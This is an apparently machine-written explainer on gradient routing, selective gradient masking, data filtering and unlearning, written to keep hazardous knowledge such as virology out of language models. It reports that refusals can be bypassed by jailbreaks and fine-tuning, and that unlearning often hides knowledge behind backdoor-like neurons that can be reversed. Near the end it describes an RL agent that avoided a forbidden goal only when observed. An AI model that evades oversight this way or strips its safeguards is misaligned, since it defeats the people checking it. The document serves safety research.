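# Gradient routing: training language models so that dual-use knowledge can be deleted or withheld

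## Dual-use knowledge and the existing ways to keep it out of a model

Gradient routing is a way of training neural networks in which each piece of training data may change only chosen parts of the network. Its main proposed use is in large language models, where a developer could gather what the model learns about a hazardous subject in one designated part of the network, called a module. The developer could then delete that module before release or switch it on only for approved users. Researchers first described the method in October 2024 and have since tried several versions of it on models with up to 5 billion parameters. The topics they have tested include virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are fields of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that can be used for both good and harm.

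Some of the knowledge needed to manufacture a vaccine is also needed to develop a biological weapon. Someone who can find flaws in a computer system can either repair them or exploit them. A language model trained on a broad sample of web pages and scientific papers learns both kinds of knowledge and stores them in a single set of weights that serves every user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dual-use dilemma for developers, because releasing the model creates a risk of misuse and withholding it forfeits the benefits. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or produce chemical, biological, radiological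 or nuclear weapons.

### Weights, gradients and the parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training measures the model's error with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. If that probability was one half, the loss on the token is about 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. A low loss on virology papers therefore means that the model predicts their text well, and many experiments on gradient routing use loss to measure knowledge.

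Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers by which the network multiplies signals as they pass through it. Each weight *w* has a gradient, the rate at which the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. The simplest training rule moves every weight a small step against its gradient:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes the gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers. In each layer, it calculates how the loss depends on the signals (the activations) and uses that to calculate how the loss depends on the weights that produced them. Under the rule above, a weight with a gradient of zero doesn't change, so a developer can choose which weights learn from a given document by setting the other weights' gradients to zero. Setting an activation's gradient to zero also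 zeroes the gradient of every earlier weight that affects the loss only through that activation.

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. For each token the network carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, from block to block, and every block adds something to it. Part of each addition comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's stream separately through a row of hidden units, also called neurons. Hidden unit *j* has a set of input weights *u*ⱼ and a set of output weights *v*ⱼ. It combines the stream *x* with its input weights, passes the result through a simple non-linear function *f*, and adds its output weights to the stream in proportion:

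MLP(*x*) = Σⱼ *f*(*u*ⱼ · *x*) *v*ⱼ

Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Because these vectors are summed, a developer can set the output weights of some hidden units to zero without changing the other terms. Removable modules depend on this property. But nothing in ordinary training makes knowledge of virology collect in a particular group of units, and deleting random units from a finished model would slightly damage its knowledge of many subjects.

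### Refusal training and output classifiers

The most common defences act on what the model produces and leave the knowledge in its weights. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples) to decline unsafe requests. An output classifier is a second model that checks the generated text and blocks anything it classifies as harmful.

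Refusal training and classifiers can both be bypassed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes refusals as easy to bypass with fine-tuning or with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, grant that both methods are improving, but cite work in which determined adversaries still got past them.

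A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep its classifiers switched on and its weights private. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without a classifier, and train it to stop refusing. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. A lasting defence, especially for open-weight models, therefore has to change what the weights contain.

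### Unlearning after training

Post-hoc unlearning trains a finished model a little further so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. The developer uses a different training objective for each of two datasets: forget data, which represents the knowledge to be removed, and retain data, which represents everything else.

To judge the result, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that they can publish without spreading the hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A consortium of academics and technical consultants developed the questions and filtered out sensitive information before release, so the test measures closely related knowledge as a proxy for the hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing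 scores about 25%. Later studies often use only the biology part (WMDP-Bio) or the cybersecurity part (WMDP-cyber), with collections of related documents as forget data.

Two unlearning methods recur as baselines in the work on gradient routing. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published along with the benchmark, trains the model so that its internal activations on forget data move toward a random direction. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on retain data close to their original values. MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, pushes the model's predictions on forget data toward equal probability for every possible next token. Training on retain data preserves the model's other abilities.

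RMU lowered scores on WMDP and kept general ability in areas such as biology and computer science, but problems appear when someone trains the model again. A low score can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model has stopped using it. Fine-tuning on the same questions cannot distinguish the two, because it might teach the answers afresh. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed an experiment to distinguish them. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains that they divided facts into two groups, chosen so that learning the first should not help a model guess the second. If fine-tuning on the first group brings back the second, the model must have held the second all along. No technique they tested removed a significant fraction of the information from the weights. Accuracy on the second group returned to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning,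 according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

Ordinary fine-tuning can restore the removed knowledge even when the new data is unrelated to it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites a study in which this happened, and attributes it to unlearning methods acting on weights that the model's general abilities also use. A developer who adapts an unlearned model to a harmless task may therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

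Studies of the networks' internals help explain why the knowledge returns so readily. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a short investigation from 2024, found that RMU works largely by adding so much noise to the residual stream when the text concerns a hazardous subject that the model becomes incoherent. Removing this noise restored most of the coherence and a significant part of the knowledge. *Erase or Hide?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, likewise found that widely used methods create neurons that suppress the target knowledge without erasing it.

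The broadest evidence of this kind is a November 2026 study by Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows research programme. They examined 23 publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the models' scores on the 1,987 questions of WMDP-cyber had fallen toward chance while their general performance held up. Instead of having each model pick a lettered option, as is usual, Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities it gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

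They also found that the scores had dropped in two distinct ways. The methods that did best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden response that only certain inputs trigger. Some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text, and the added noise disrupted the calculation of the answer. With another group of methods, including one that trains the model to do worse on the forget data, the network seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. These methods also harmed performance on unrelated text. In some models, restoring a small set of altered neurons (a few dozen out of roughly 460,000, according to 凤凰网) brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing.

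The count of 14 is based only on which answer a model ranks first, and the study did not test whether any of the models could help a person carry out an attack. Even so, it is evidence against treating a low benchmark score as proof of removal. A Microsoft study reached a similar conclusion by changing the questions and using strategic prompts, as Hughes (2026) reports in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget any cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the list of data to remove. According to Infobae, they suggest separating the hazardous information during training.

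### Filtering the training data

The simplest training-time method is data filtering, which removes documents containing hazardous knowledge from the corpus before training begins. Every later experiment with removable modules uses a filtered model as its baseline, because a model that was not trained on a subject is the closest available approximation to one whose knowledge of it has been fully removed.

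*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most thorough public test of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion were for annealing, a final stage of training with a larger share of high-quality and specialised text. The models differed in what had been removed from their training data.

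The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 biology documents that accompany WMDP, and a program flagged every document in the corpus that contained two or more of these terms. In the second, a smaller model classified the flagged documents by whether they concerned hazardous biology. The team had trained this classifier on 198,184 documents, some of them labelled by experts. Running it took about 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

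One model's "strong" filter removed every document that the word list flagged, without any review by the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase. The "weak" filter was identical in the main phase, but in the annealing phase it used the classifier to review the flagged documents. The classifier cleared nearly half of them, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. All the filtered models trained on replacement text, or repeated some text, to match the unfiltered baseline's total number of tokens.

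The filtered models scored at chance on a version of WMDP-Bio in which the model scores the text of each answer instead of choosing a letter. On the ordinary multiple-choice version they scored below the baseline, but circuit breaking lowered the score further. Circuit breaking is a safeguard added after training that scrambles the model's activations when a hazardous subject comes up, much as RMU does. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss from filtering on general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or language prediction.

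The difference was larger when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models. They fine-tuned each one on the same 24,453 biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model further on the removed subject to see how easily the knowledge returns. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The filtered models were the most resistant to every attack except one, which directly altered the models' activations while they answered multiple-choice questions. That attack failed when the same models had to score the answer text, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect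 that it taught them to do better on multiple-choice tests in general.

A smaller experiment by Shilov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, tried to remove knowledge of biology by several methods, and measured how many tokens of biology text each model needed to return to the loss of a model trained on unfiltered data. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens, the one trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and the one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science needed 92 million.

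O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. Ten thousand steps is a modest amount of training, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can usually run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That argument is weaker against an attacker who already has a suitable collection of papers, and nobody has yet established how much effort it would take to assemble a genuinely dangerous one. Their models were also fairly weak, had no training in following instructions, and were tested only with multiple-choice questions about a proxy for dangerous biology. Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information that a user supplies in the prompt.

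Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from the training data sometimes leaves a model easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that toxicity is a tendency that a model can display without precise information, whereas the details of a laboratory technique come from a small number of documents and are hard to reconstruct without them. This explanation fits the choice of virology and similar subjects in the later experiments, where the aim is to remove facts and skills.

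#### What filtering misses, and what it wastes

How well a filter works depends on how accurately it labels documents. Its recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* reached 98% recall but only 44% precision. At those rates, 56 of every 100 flagged documents are harmless, and 2 of every 100 hazardous documents get through. Shilov and colleagues attribute the loss of more than 8% of the training data to this imprecision. O'Brien and colleagues instead report that the word list alone removed the 8.42% of documents missing from the main phase, and that the classifier brought documents back. On either account, a developer who wants to catch nearly everything has to discard a lot of harmless text.

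Filters also miss some hazardous text, and the model learns from it in full because ordinary training updates the weights on a missed document exactly as on any other. If a corpus contained a million hazardous documents, a filter with 98% recall would leave 20,000 of them in the training data. Better labels would help, but labelling a modern corpus is expensive, so developers rely on keyword searches and small classifiers, which miss passages whose meaning depends on context. Hazardous passages also appear inside otherwise harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, so the same missed documents could do more harm as models grow.

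In Anthropic's own test, filtering only partly removed harmful capabilities. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and beneficial capabilities survived. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents may work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that this can shape a model's abilities at reasonable cost and without perfect labels. It would also discard less useful text when a paper contains one harmful paragraph.

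The second drawback affects people with a legitimate use for the knowledge. A model trained without virology is of little help to a vaccine laboratory, and the developer cannot add virology without further training. To serve both that laboratory and the general public, the developer needs two models. Roland and colleagues use the term "capability profile" for the set of subjects that a given version of a model keeps. They regard training a separate model for each profile as the gold standard of access control, since each model would lack exactly the knowledge its users should not have. But *N* profiles require *N* training runs and *N* deployed models, and four subjects that can each be present or absent allow sixteen profiles. For the largest models, even a second run would be very expensive.

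### Adapters and experts

To reduce the total amount of training, a developer can filter all the hazardous subjects out of the data, train one base model on what remains, and then fine-tune a separate copy on the data for each subject. Most of the training happens only once, but the developer must still run several full models, some of which may see little use.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the copies much smaller. It freezes the base model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the base model has a table of weights *W*, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. A 4,096 by 4,096 table *W* contains about 16.8 million weights, while *B* and *A* with a width of 16 contain about 131,000 together. A server can therefore keep one base model in memory and attach a different LoRA adapter for each group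 of users. Roland and colleagues doubt that adapters have the capacity to learn a subject as thoroughly as a model does in its original training. Any hazardous text the filter missed also influences the base model's weights, which all users share.

Another line of work divides the network itself. A mixture of experts replaces the single MLP in a block with many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router, a small component that learns during training to send each token to a few of them. This is efficient because the model can have many weights but use only a fraction of them on any one token. The router learns whatever division of labour lowers the loss, and nothing in that training makes it put all of virology in one expert that a developer could then remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes an unlearning method that looks for the experts most involved in a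 hazardous subject and overwrites weights only in those, but the finished model still keeps those experts.

Suchin Gururangan and colleagues introduced DEMix, short for "domain expert mixture", in 2021. Each block has one expert MLP for each domain of text, such as medical papers, legal documents or news, and during training a document's label, rather than a router, determines which expert processes it. A medical paper therefore updates the medical expert and leaves the legal one unchanged. After training, the developer can add an expert for a new domain, or remove one to restrict the model's access to that domain, without retraining the rest. Roland and colleagues list these domain-specific modules among the ideas their own method builds on.

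Removing a DEMix expert leaves some of what the model learned from that expert's documents, because the attention heads and other shared weights are trained on text from every domain. The design also depends on correct labels, because a virology paper labeled as news trains the news expert.

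## Gradient routing as first proposed in 2024

In a DEMix layer, a document's label determines both which expert processes the document and which expert learns from it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) separated the two. The whole network, including the module, processes every document, and the label determines only which weights learn from it. The five researchers collaborated through ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), a research programme, with Alexander Turner supervising. They posted the paper on 6 October 2024 and a revised version on 29 November.

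### The routed derivative

Backpropagation treats a network as a graph. The nodes are the weights and all the quantities computed from them, ending with the loss, and an edge runs from each node to every node that depends on it directly. To find how the loss depends on a node *v*, ordinary backpropagation looks at each node *u* that *v* feeds into. It multiplies the effect of *u* on the loss by the effect of *v* on *u*, and adds up the results. Gradient routing puts one more factor into each product:

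*D*ᵢ(*v*) = Σᵤ *α*ᵢ(*v*, *u*) · *D*ᵢ(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*

Here *D*ᵢ(*v*) is the routed derivative for training example *i*, which training uses in place of the true derivative of the loss. The developer chooses *α*ᵢ(*v*, *u*), the factor for the edge from *v* to *u* when the network trains on that example. The calculation starts at the loss, where the derivative is 1.

If every *α* is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary backpropagation. An *α* of 0 blocks the gradient along its edge, and an *α* of 0.5 halves it. A negative *α* reverses the gradient, so training moves the affected weights in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

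The factors apply only during the backward pass, when gradients are computed. The forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction, is unchanged, and any standard optimiser can use the modified gradients.

Choosing a factor for every edge and every example would take a great deal of memory. Cloud and colleagues instead divide the data into a few groups, usually forget data and retain data, and mask only a small set of edges, such as the outputs of certain MLP neurons. In the programming library PyTorch, one line does the work:

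```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

In this line, `act` is a layer's output and `x` is what the next layer receives. `detach()` returns the same numbers but blocks the gradient. The two terms add up to `act` for any mask, so the prediction does not change. Only the first term carries a gradient, which is multiplied by the mask. The extra computation is negligible compared with a transformer's matrix multiplications.

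### A worked example with two neurons

As an example, a network has two neurons and the output *y* = *a*·*h*₁ + *b*·*h*₂, where *h*₁ = *w*₁·*x* and *h*₂ = *w*₂·*x*. Neuron 2 is the module. With *x* = 1, *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5 and *a* = *b* = 1, the network outputs 1. The target is 2 and the loss is ½(*y* − 2)², so the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is *y* − 2 = −1.

In ordinary training, the gradient of *w*₁ is −1 · *a* · *x* = −1, and the gradient of *a* is −1 · *h*₁ = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises *w*₁ to 0.6 and *a* to 1.05. The same happens to *w*₂ and *b*, and the output rises to 1.26. If the developer then deletes neuron 2, the output is 1.05 × 0.6 = 0.63. Neuron 1 alone produced 0.5 before the step, so it has learned as much from the example as the module has.

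Now suppose the developer masks the gradient at *h*₁. The weight *w*₁ affects the loss only through *h*₁, so its gradient becomes zero and it stays at 0.5. The weight *a* comes after the mask, so its gradient is still −0.5 and it moves to 1.05 as before. After neuron 2 is deleted, the output is 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525. The mask has prevented about four-fifths of the change in neuron 1's output. The rest remains because masking the activation *h*₁ does not stop *a* from updating.

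A transformer has the same gap. Masking a hidden unit protects its input weights, but forget data can still update its output weights, the attention heads and any layer without a mask.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For removing knowledge from language models, Cloud and colleagues designed a procedure with three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons, with random initial weights, to the MLPs of some layers.
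2. **Route.** Train the model to predict the next token as usual. On selected tokens in forget data, masks weaken or reverse the gradients at the original neurons of those layers, while the new neurons learn at full strength. On retain data, all the neurons learn.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data.

The fine-tuning is necessary because the new neurons contribute to every prediction during training, including those about ordinary text, so the rest of the network has not been trained to predict without them.

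#### Removing trees from children's stories

The most extensive test used an eight-layer, 28-million-parameter transformer and 400,000 short children's stories written by a language model. The forget data were all the stories containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, about 20% of the total. The team added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers.

The mask on a token's gradient depended on how much more often the token appeared in forget stories than in the others. "The" is common in both, so all neurons learned from it in full. "Bird" was about four times as frequent in forget stories, so the original neurons received a reduced gradient from it. For "tree", the mask on the original neurons was −0.75. In the two-neuron example, a mask of −0.75 at *h*₁ would lower *w*₁ from 0.5 to 0.425, and after deletion neuron 1 would output about 0.45, less than before the step.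 Training therefore pushed the original neurons to predict "tree" worse, beyond just keeping them from learning it.

Cloud and colleagues raise a possible objection to this. The original neurons might learn to lower the probability of the masked tokens while the new neurons learn to raise it, in what they call an "internal tug of war". Deleting the new neurons would then raise the loss on forget stories even if the model had lost no knowledge of trees. They found preliminary evidence against this. Compared with a model trained without any forget stories, the routed model had a higher loss on the tokens they had not routed and a lower loss on those they had. They still describe how training unfolds under gradient routing as an open question.

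To imitate imperfect labelling, the team hid the labels of a random share of the forget stories and treated those stories as retain data. They compared four methods:

- Expand, Route, Ablate;
- data filtering, which trained a new model without the labelled forget stories;
- RMU, applied to a conventionally trained model;
- a DEMix model with one expert for retain stories and one for forget stories, from which they deleted the forget expert.

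For each method, the researchers measured how much the loss on forget stories rose, and how much of this rise remained after they retrained the model on 64 forget stories. They also measured the loss on retain stories, which shows how much the method harmed the model's other abilities.

Expand, Route, Ablate raised the average loss on forget stories to 1.91 when labels were complete, compared with 1.47 for a conventional model, according to figures the team first reported in October. RMU raised the loss more, but retraining on 64 stories undid most of the increase. Models trained on filtered data were the most resistant to retraining.

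The team judged their method less favourably in November than in October. In *Gradient Routing*, a talk from 23 October, Turner (2024) described the routed model as slightly easier to retrain than a model that had never seen the stories, and much harder to retrain than one treated with RMU. In the November paper, the team also accounted for the fact that routing makes the model worse at predicting stories in general. After retraining, the routed model did have a higher loss on forget stories than the RMU model, but part of that loss was there before the team deleted anything. Once they subtracted it, the two methods were equally robust. Applying RMU after Expand, Route, Ablate worked better than either alone.

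At every level of labelling below 100%, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on forget stories more than any other method did, both before and after retraining. Data filtering did worse because a filtered model learns about trees from every story that the filter misses. The difference between the two was small, however. With 60% of the forget stories labelled, the October figures after retraining were 1.53 for routing and 1.49 for filtering.

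A control experiment supports the claim that routing was responsible. The team added the same neurons to another model and trained it without masks. Deleting those neurons afterwards had almost no effect on the loss.

The method also damaged the model's other abilities. In the October figures, the loss on retain stories was 1.67, compared with 1.59 for a conventional model, and the damage grew with the amount of data the team routed. The damage is also visible in the models' stories. Given an opening sentence about a big oak tree, a model trained without forget stories wrote about a shiny character called Bob who goes to a shop to buy thread. The story was mostly grammatical but seemed to show no knowledge of what an oak tree was. The routed model mentioned birds, squirrels and branches, but in ungrammatical sentences such as "The down the an ice cream truck and snow started to fall." Its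 stories about a girl named Lily also contained broken sentences, though fewer. The routed model therefore probably kept some knowledge of trees, and some of the rise in its loss on forget stories probably came from damaged grammar.

#### Removing virology from a larger model

Cloud and colleagues then tried the method on a 20-layer model with 0.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To make sure the training data covered virology, they added about half of the biology papers that accompany WMDP.

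The masks depended on the token to be predicted, and no documents were labeled. The 20 virology-related tokens included "virus", "RNA", "PCR", "vaccine" and "influenza", as well as more general terms such as "cell", "gene" and "tumor". When the token to be predicted was one of these, the masks directed the update to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, 640 in all. The mask on the other neurons in those layers was a tiny negative number, in effect zero.

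After training, the team deleted the 640 neurons and repaired the model with 32 steps of training on FineWeb-Edu. They then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with 20 steps of training on two WMDP papers, and recorded the lowest loss the model reached on other papers from the same collection.

| Text | Loss before deletion | Loss after deletion | Loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
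| WMDP biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| The same papers, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Deletion alone raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and by 1.69 on the biology papers, so it did not single out virology. The rise was smaller on general text only after the repair. A rise of 0.182 means that the probability the model gave to the correct token fell by about 17% on geometric average, and a rise of 0.032 means a fall of about 3%.

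The model also became worse at predicting words in the papers other than the 20 chosen ones. With those 20 left out of the calculation, the loss still rose by 0.171 (second row of the table).

In the comments on the team's post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Gradient Routing*, a reader objected to the retraining test. The team had used about 4 million tokens of varied text to restore the model's performance on general text, but had tried to restore virology by repeating the same two papers. Performance on general text could have recovered further simply because the model received far more training on it. The team accepted the criticism and ran a new test, retraining the model on its original mixture of general text and biology papers. Over 12 runs, the loss on general text returned almost to its original value, while the loss on biology papers stayed about 0.1 above its original value,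 a smaller difference than in the first test.

Even the fairer test leaves it unclear how much knowledge of virology the model had lost. The team did not train a filtered model of this size for comparison, and they measured only loss on text, not whether the model could still answer questions. They also did not report the loss on equally technical papers from another field, which would show whether the repair had simply favoured ordinary prose over scientific writing.

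### The absorption hypothesis

In both language-model experiments, the effects of routing extended beyond the data that the team had labelled. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation that they call absorption, which has three steps:

1. Routing a limited set of examples to a module creates features there that are useful for a broader subject.
2. Because the module takes part in every prediction, these features also reduce the model's error on related examples that nobody has labelled.
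3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

For example, suppose that earlier labelled examples have raised *w*₂ in the two-neuron network to 1.5, and the other weights still have their starting values. An unlabelled example then arrives with *x* = 1 and a target of 2, and no mask applies to it. The output is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which matches the target. The error is zero, so every gradient is zero and neuron 1 learns nothing. A real module would predict unlabelled text only partly, and the remaining error would still change the other weights somewhat.

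In DEMix, the second step cannot happen, because an unlabelled forget story goes to the retain expert and the forget expert is inactive while the model processes it. In the example, neuron 2 would contribute nothing, and the output would be 0.5 with an error of 1.5. One step of training would raise *w*₁ to 0.65 and *a* to 1.075, so neuron 1 alone would output about 0.70. The retain expert therefore learns the subject from the unlabelled stories, even if the forget expert has already learned it.

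DEMix failed when some labels were missing. At every level of labelling below 100%, deleting the forget expert made the model better at predicting forget stories. Cloud and colleagues take this as support for absorption, but the difference in training set size could explain much of it. The forget expert had trained only on the labelled forget stories, while the retain expert had trained on the unlabelled ones and all of the far more numerous retain stories.

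Another experiment supports the first step of the hypothesis more directly. The team trained a 303-million-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu and routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers in the residual stream across layers 6 to 18. After training, they ranked tokens by how closely their output weights aligned with that number. "California" came first, followed by related tokens they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento". When they changed the number while the model generated text, four of the five samples they published mentioned California.

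In the experiments with missing labels and with the 20 virology tokens, deleting a module affected more than the labelled data. This also fits the hypothesis, but it could have other causes, including general damage to the network. Cloud and colleagues did not measure how much the other weights had learned from unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues later did, by estimating leakage and comparing the sizes of gradients in different parts of a network.

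The story experiment also removed labels at random, so the labelled stories were representative of the unlabelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as papers that describe a hazardous technique without the standard vocabulary. A module trained on typical papers might absorb less from unusual ones.

The team tested the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with two goals, a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to go only to the diamond. In most episodes they could see that the agent had reached a goal but not which one. When they could tell, they routed the update to one of two experts, one for each goal, and after training they switched off the ghost expert. When the researchers could identify the goal 5% of the time, this agent did about as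 well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much information. An agent trained by simply penalizing the visits to the ghost that researchers could identify learned to avoid the ghost when they could tell which goal it reached and to go there otherwise.

### Sensitivity, damage and overlapping abilities

The results depended on many choices, including which tokens to route, which neurons to route them to, and how strong to make the masks. Cloud and colleagues found it hard to balance the removal of forget data against performance on everything else. When they routed data to attention heads instead of MLP neurons, deletion greatly reduced the model's performance on retain data. They also could not get Expand, Route, Ablate to work on a model that had already been trained. A developer using the method would therefore have had to choose which subject to route before pretraining,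 and to repeat the training run to correct a bad choice.

Another limitation is that masks based on individual tokens don't depend on context. "Culture" has different meanings in a paper on growing bacteria and a review of a novel, but the mask is the same for both uses. The approach worked surprisingly well for virology, which has a distinctive vocabulary, but Cloud and colleagues expect that some subjects will need masks that take whole passages into account.

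Some abilities may also be too closely connected to separate. The team's simplest experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from it. They routed handwritten digits 0–4 to one half of the list and digits 5–9 to the other. A second network, trained to reconstruct images from the half meant for 5–9, had an average error of 0.08 on those digits and 0.32 on the others, so the separation had largely succeeded. But this worked only with a penalty that kept the numbers in the list small. Without the penalty, an autoencoder trained only on digits 5–9 produced a list from which digits 0–4 could be reconstructed just as accurately.

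Handwritten digits are made of similar strokes, so a network that has learned some of them has learned most of what it needs for the rest. If a hazardous subject overlaps with related subjects in the same way, neither filtering nor routing will make a model ignorant of it while preserving the related knowledge. Cloud and colleagues give cybersecurity as an example. They argue that routing might still offer a better trade-off than filtering, because a developer could delete a narrower set of abilities, but they do not claim that routing avoids the trade-off.

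Readers of the LessWrong post raised two further objections. One reader pointed out that earlier kinds of modular training had never caught on because networks that share all their weights between tasks perform better. If routing also lowers performance, developers of the most capable models have little reason to adopt it. Another reader thought RMU was easier to reverse than methods that directly train the model to do worse on forget data, and wanted gradient routing compared with those methods. The team replied that methods applied after training were unlikely to remove an ability reinforced throughout training, but agreed that there was not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

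One member of the team wrote that the basic idea was sound but that "we don't have the method quite right yet", and put the chance of finding a more stable version with smaller drawbacks at about 40%. Without such an improvement, he saw no point in trying larger models. The team was already working on masking the gradients of individual weights instead of activations. In the two-neuron example, this would let a developer hold both *w*₁ and *a* fixed, so neuron 1 would still output exactly 0.5 after the module was removed.

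## Selective gradient masking: blocking updates to the weights themselves

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a version of gradient routing that can hold both *w*₁ and *a* fixed. Two of the eight researchers, Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, had also worked on the 2024 paper. The method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes the gradient of every weight as usual, then sets some of those gradients to zero before the optimiser uses them. Because the masking happens after backpropagation, the developer can choose exactly which weights a document may change.

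### Three streams of training data

A developer using SGTM first reserves a module in every transformer block, made up of one or more attention heads and some of the MLP's hidden units, including their output weights. Almost all the other weights form the core, which remains after deletion. A classifier then sorts the training data. Documents it confidently assigns to the hazardous subject are labelled as forget data, and some that it confidently assigns elsewhere are labelled as retain data. The rest stay unlabelled, including any hazardous documents the classifier missed.

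| Data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Whole network | Module only |
| Labelled retain data | Module set to zero | Core only |
| Unlabelled data | Whole network | Module and core |

Setting the module to zero on labelled retain data also zeroes its activations, so it receives no gradient and the core learns to predict ordinary text without it. After training, the developer sets the module to zero permanently. Because the core has already been trained to work without the module, SGTM has no repair training step like the one in Expand, Route, Ablate.

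A weight can keep moving after its gradient drops to zero, because AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, updates each weight using running averages of its past gradients. Roland and colleagues therefore follow Shilov and colleagues in giving each group of weights its own optimiser. The developer can then keep the core unchanged on forget data by skipping its optimiser.

#### The two-neuron example again

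In the two-neuron network, the forget example has *x* = 1 and a target of 2. The gradients are the same as in ordinary training: −1 for *w*₁ and *w*₂, and −0.5 for *a* and *b*. SGTM discards the gradients for neuron 1's weights, *w*₁ and *a*. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w*₂ rises to 0.6 and *b* to 1.05, and the network's output rises from 1 to 1.13. When the developer deletes neuron 2, neuron 1 outputs 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as before the step. After the same deletion, the output was 0.63 with ordinary training and 0.525 with the activation *h*₁ masked. The extra 0.025 from activation masking is small, but in a long training run forget data would keep adding to it through the output weights.

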